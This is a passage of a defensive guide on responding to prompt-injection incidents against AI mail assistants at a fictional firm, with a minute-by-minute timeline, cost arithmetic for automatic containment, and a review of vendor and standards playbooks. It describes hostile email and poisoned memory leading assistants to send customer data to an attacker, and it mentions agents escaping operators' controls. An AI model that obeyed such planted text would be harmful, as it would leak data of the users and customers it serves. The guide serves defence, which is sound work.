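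An agent's memory needs separate attention. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) explains that anything an agent saves becomes a privileged input when the agent later reads it, so planted text can affect new sessions long after the original email has gone. The coalition's procedure for poisoned memory is to isolate the session, suspend access to the suspicious entries, compare them with earlier ones, and then delete or relabel them. Wiping the whole memory would be quicker and safer, but users would lose their saved preferences. A reasonable compromise is to restore a copy from before the hostile text arrived, if the vendor keeps one.

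Agent Memory Guard, an open-source OWASP tool, checks every read from and write to an agent's memory. It stores hashes of entries that should never change so it can detect tampering. It checks other entries for known signs of injection, so a plausible false fact could get through.

### The mail-assistant incident, minute by minute

In the attack on Ruth's assistant, the price list left at 11:06:02. Suppose Brennick has the rule that detects outside content followed by sensitive data and an outgoing message, and that its assistant keeps the records an analyst needs.

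| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:06 | The rule raises an alert |
| 11:14 | An analyst opens it, sees that Ruth asked only for a summary, and phones her. She knows nothing about the email to the outside address |
| 11:17 | The analyst pauses Ruth's assistant and copies the context, tool calls and saved notes |
| 11:22 | The analyst starts a search of all 400 mailboxes for the hostile text, which will take about half an hour |
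| 11:25 | The IT manager has to decide what happens to everyone else's assistant in the meantime |

The manager knows that one assistant followed the email but not whether anyone else received it. The options are:

| Option | If only Ruth received the email | If colleagues received it too |
|---|---|---|
| Let the assistants run | No disruption | More documents could leave |
| Withdraw email sending and file search | People do these tasks by hand for half an hour | Summaries could still mislead people |
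| Stop every assistant | People lose their summaries as well | No assistant can act on the text |

The manager withdraws the assistants' email sending and file search for everyone, and blocks outside images in their answers because EchoLeak sent data out that way. The evidence concerns a single mailbox, but someone who has written a convincing email can easily send it to many people. Leaving the assistants unrestricted would suit a firm that relies on them, and watching them might reveal what the attacker wants, but Brennick already has the hostile text.

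The same decision would be more disruptive at half past four, when staff use the assistants to chase delivery confirmations. The manager could instead leave email sending on and require users to confirm each message, though busy users might approve a bad one.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:55 | The search finds the text in nine mailboxes. Four assistants had read it, and one besides Ruth's had emailed a folder of customer letters to the same address at 11:12 |
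| 12:10 | The SOC removes the message from all nine mailboxes and keeps a copy |
| 12:30 | An analyst reads the letters and finds a customer's password for its delivery portal. Brennick phones the customer, who changes it |
| 12:50 | The analyst finds that one assistant has saved the attacker's address as a customer contact, and deletes the entry |
| 14:00 | The SOC tests the assistant in a safe copy, with the hostile text and without it |
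| 15:00 | The manager restores the tools, with confirmation switched on for outgoing email |

The letters triggered no alert because nobody had marked them as sensitive. They left before anyone opened the alert about the price list, so no decision at 11:25 could have prevented this. The manager's choice was reasonable given the available evidence, and it would have been equally reasonable if the search had found only Ruth's copy.

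The saved contact could have caused a new leak weeks later. If an employee had asked the assistant to send that customer the latest prices, it might have sent them to the attacker with no hostile email in its context. An analyst would have seen a legitimate request and an address from the assistant's own notes.

### When to let software contain an attack

Ruth's assistant sent the price list 54 seconds after it read her mail, and the Drift attacker exported Cloudflare's support cases in under four minutes. People can't respond that quickly, so only software could have stopped either loss once it had begun. Microsoft recommends using Sentinel, its SIEM, to build automated procedures that can revoke an agent's credentials, quarantine a model's endpoint (the address where applications reach it) and retrieve the full history of prompts and responses. Microsoft argues that without such procedures,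 analysts improvise and responses vary between incidents.

The trouble is that most alerts are false. Let *p* be the precision of an alert, *L* the loss that an automatic action prevents when the alert is real, and *C* the cost of the same action when the alert is false. The action pays for itself only if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

At a precision of 2%, acting on an alert is worthwhile only if *L* is more than 49 times *C*. If asking a user to confirm one email costs £1 of their time, a real attack would have to cost more than £49. If suspending every assistant at Brennick costs £4,000, the attack would have to cost more than £196,000. For an attack that would cost between those two amounts, the same alert justifies holding the email until the user confirms it, but not suspending the assistants.

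The number of alerts also matters. If the sequence rule raises 80 false alerts a day and each held email takes two minutes to approve, Brennick loses less than three hours of staff time a day. If each alert instead suspended one person's assistant for half an hour, employees would lose 40 hours of assistant use a day and would soon ask for the rule to be switched off.

Attackers can also exploit automatic containment. Someone who learned that a crude injection suspends an assistant could send one every morning to keep the firm from using the assistant. Holding only the suspicious action limits this harm, because the assistant's other functions keep working.

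Saving the evidence is the safest step to automate, because a false alarm wastes only storage and some privacy is lost. It should run before any action that might erase the session. Use of a decoy credential is a better trigger for automatic revocation than most alerts, though the company's own secret scanner could set it off. Automatic action is somewhat easier to justify at night, because fewer people are using the assistant and an attacker could have hours before an analyst arrives.

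### Who makes the decision and who has to know

In the coalition's example of how to divide responsibilities, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers do the work and legal staff advise. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) assigns the decision to roll back or switch off a model to a "model governance lead". A haulage firm with a six-person SOC probably has nobody with that title. It should still choose someone in advance to make the decision, with a deputy for nights and holidays, and let analysts pause a single user's assistant without asking.

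When the agent belongs to a vendor, the customer and the vendor each control part of the response. Brennick can revoke the assistant's tokens and block its access to the mail service without the vendor's agreement, but it can't shut down the vendor's servers, delete copies of its data there or find out which other customers have the same problem. The coalition makes vendors responsible for securing the systems that run the model, and customers responsible for the context they supply, for filtering in their own applications and for detecting incidents. Responsibility for an injected email is unclear, because the text came from the customer's inbox and the vendor's product acted on it. If the customer waits for agreement on who was at fault before containing the incident, the attacker has more time.

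OWASP advises customers of a compromised model provider to demand the root cause, the remedies and a timetable for further controls. For compromised third-party components, it suggests obtaining the vendor's written confirmation that the incident is closed. A vendor has little reason to provide any of this quickly unless the contract requires it, so OWASP also recommends contract terms on notifying customers of a breach.

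Brennick would have to tell several groups about the mail-assistant incident:

- **Employees** whose assistants read the text, because their summaries may be wrong.
- **The vendor**, which can check other customers and improve its filters.
- **The customers** whose letters left, starting with the one whose password was in them.
- **The data-protection regulator**, if the law requires it, because the letters contain personal information. The price list alone probably wouldn't require a report.

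The coalition lists the laws that may apply to an AI incident, including the GDPR for personal data, the EU's NIS2 for critical infrastructure and DORA for finance, and breach-notification laws in all 50 American states. It recommends getting legal advice because the laws' deadlines and definitions differ. A prompt injection that leaks personal data can trigger the same duties as a conventional break-in, even if nobody stole a password.

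### Microsoft's playbook and its limits

In March 2026 Microsoft published a playbook for prompt abuse, its term for inputs deliberately worded to make an AI system do what its designers did not intend. The playbook's example, based on a known technique called HashJack, is the news link whose hidden fragment makes an unapproved AI tool slant a finance analyst's summary. No data leaves the company in this example.

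The playbook has five steps, and Microsoft ties each one to its own products:

1. **Gain visibility.** Defender for Cloud Apps finds unapproved AI tools, and Purview identifies sensitive files in the same workflow.
2. **Monitor prompts.** Purview logs interactions with sensitive data, while filters remove hidden fragments from web addresses.
3. **Secure access.** Entra, the directory service, restricts which tools and devices can reach company resources, and Defender blocks unapproved ones.
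4. **Investigate and respond.** Sentinel connects AI activity with web addresses and files. Administrators can use Entra to block access or change permissions.
5. **Keep watch.** The company maintains a list of approved tools and trains employees to question AI output.

For a company that already pays for these products, the playbook is a useful guide to where to look. A company that uses other products can follow the same order but has to find an equivalent for each step. Microsoft also probably expects too much of the playbook's tools. It expects the second step to ensure that hidden instructions cannot distort summaries, partly through safeguards in Copilot and Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The scenario involves a different tool, so those safeguards would not have protected the analyst.

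Only the fourth step deals with an incident that has already happened, and in the scenario it amounts to connecting the records and restricting access. A SOC should also search for other employees who received the link, tell the analyst that the summary is unreliable, and find out whether anyone has used it in a decision. OWASP similarly recommends that customers of a compromised model provider reassess everything the model produced during the compromise.

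### What NIST, the coalition and OWASP recommend

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the guidance that most of the others build on. According to the coalition, the 2025 revision of NIST's general incident response guide, SP 800-61 revision 3, replaced a linear sequence of steps with six continuing functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The guide describes outcomes more than procedures, so an organisation can fit AI incidents into it but will need more detailed instructions to respond to them.

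NIST's Cyber AI Profile is meant to apply the same functions to AI. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), recommends coordinating with AI vendors during an incident, creating separate criteria and categories for AI incidents, and deciding beforehand what should trigger the rollback of an AI component. For several other parts of the response, including escalation, it says only that standard cybersecurity practices apply to securing AI systems. The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), so the final version could be quite different.

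The newer *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) has a narrower purpose. It covers highly capable agents that escape their operators' controls during training or evaluation, and defines such an incident as one in which neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent's actions. The attack on Ruth's assistant falls outside this definition because an adversary directed the assistant's actions. Some of the practices would still suit Brennick, such as checking and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance leaves victims exposed.

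The coalition goes furthest towards instructions that a SOC could run. Its framework includes playbooks in CACAO, a standard format for response procedures that software can carry out. The playbook for prompt injection chooses an action by the route of the attack:

| Route | Action |
|---|---|
| The user's input | Suspend the session and have a person review it |
| Retrieved web content | Check, re-rank or remove the retrieved documents |
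| The agent's configuration | Take the agent offline |

Each route then leads to a SOC alert and an incident record. For retrieved content, the playbook has no steps for pausing the agent, finding other agents that read the text or checking what has already left. By following only the playbook, Brennick would have cleaned up Ruth's context but missed the customer letters.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* describes its playbooks as immediately usable by security teams, which seems optimistic. The prompt-injection playbook contains "decision" steps, which aren't in the framework's own list of CACAO step types, so software that follows the standard strictly might reject the playbook. The playbook also starts by scanning for known attack templates, and a newly worded attack could evade that scan.

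OWASP gives the most practical advice on business impact. It recommends finding out which processes depend on a model before taking it offline. Its example time limits for a critical incident are 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore the service. Brennick met all three in the worked example, but wouldn't have if the email had arrived at 3 a.m. Many of OWASP's steps for removing an attack concern training data and model files, which a firm that buys its assistant doesn't control. OWASP also suggests a response team of eight to 15 people for a company of Brennick's size, which is more than the firm has in its entire SOC.

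The coalition, OWASP and the NIST draft broadly agree that a company should know which AI systems it runs, keep records of prompts and outputs, involve the vendor, and write AI-specific procedures before an incident. They give less guidance on the decision Brennick's manager faced, when the evidence covered one mailbox but the tool served 400 people.

The coalition and OWASP also recommend quarterly exercises for many companies, and the coalition adds practical drills in which teams test their containment and measure how long it takes. These recommendations don't show that the procedures work, and a written time limit isn't evidence that a SOC can meet it. Brennick could run a simple test by placing a harmless instruction in a test mailbox and asking an analyst to pause the assistant, save its context and list every other inbox that contains the text. If the analyst can't find the pause control,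 or if pausing deletes the session, the firm can fix that before a real attack.

The coalition suggests reviewing a real incident within one or two weeks of resolving it. Brennick's review might conclude that accounts clerks' assistants rarely need to send files to new addresses, which would justify removing that ability. The review should also consider whether marking customer letters as sensitive would be worth the extra false alerts.
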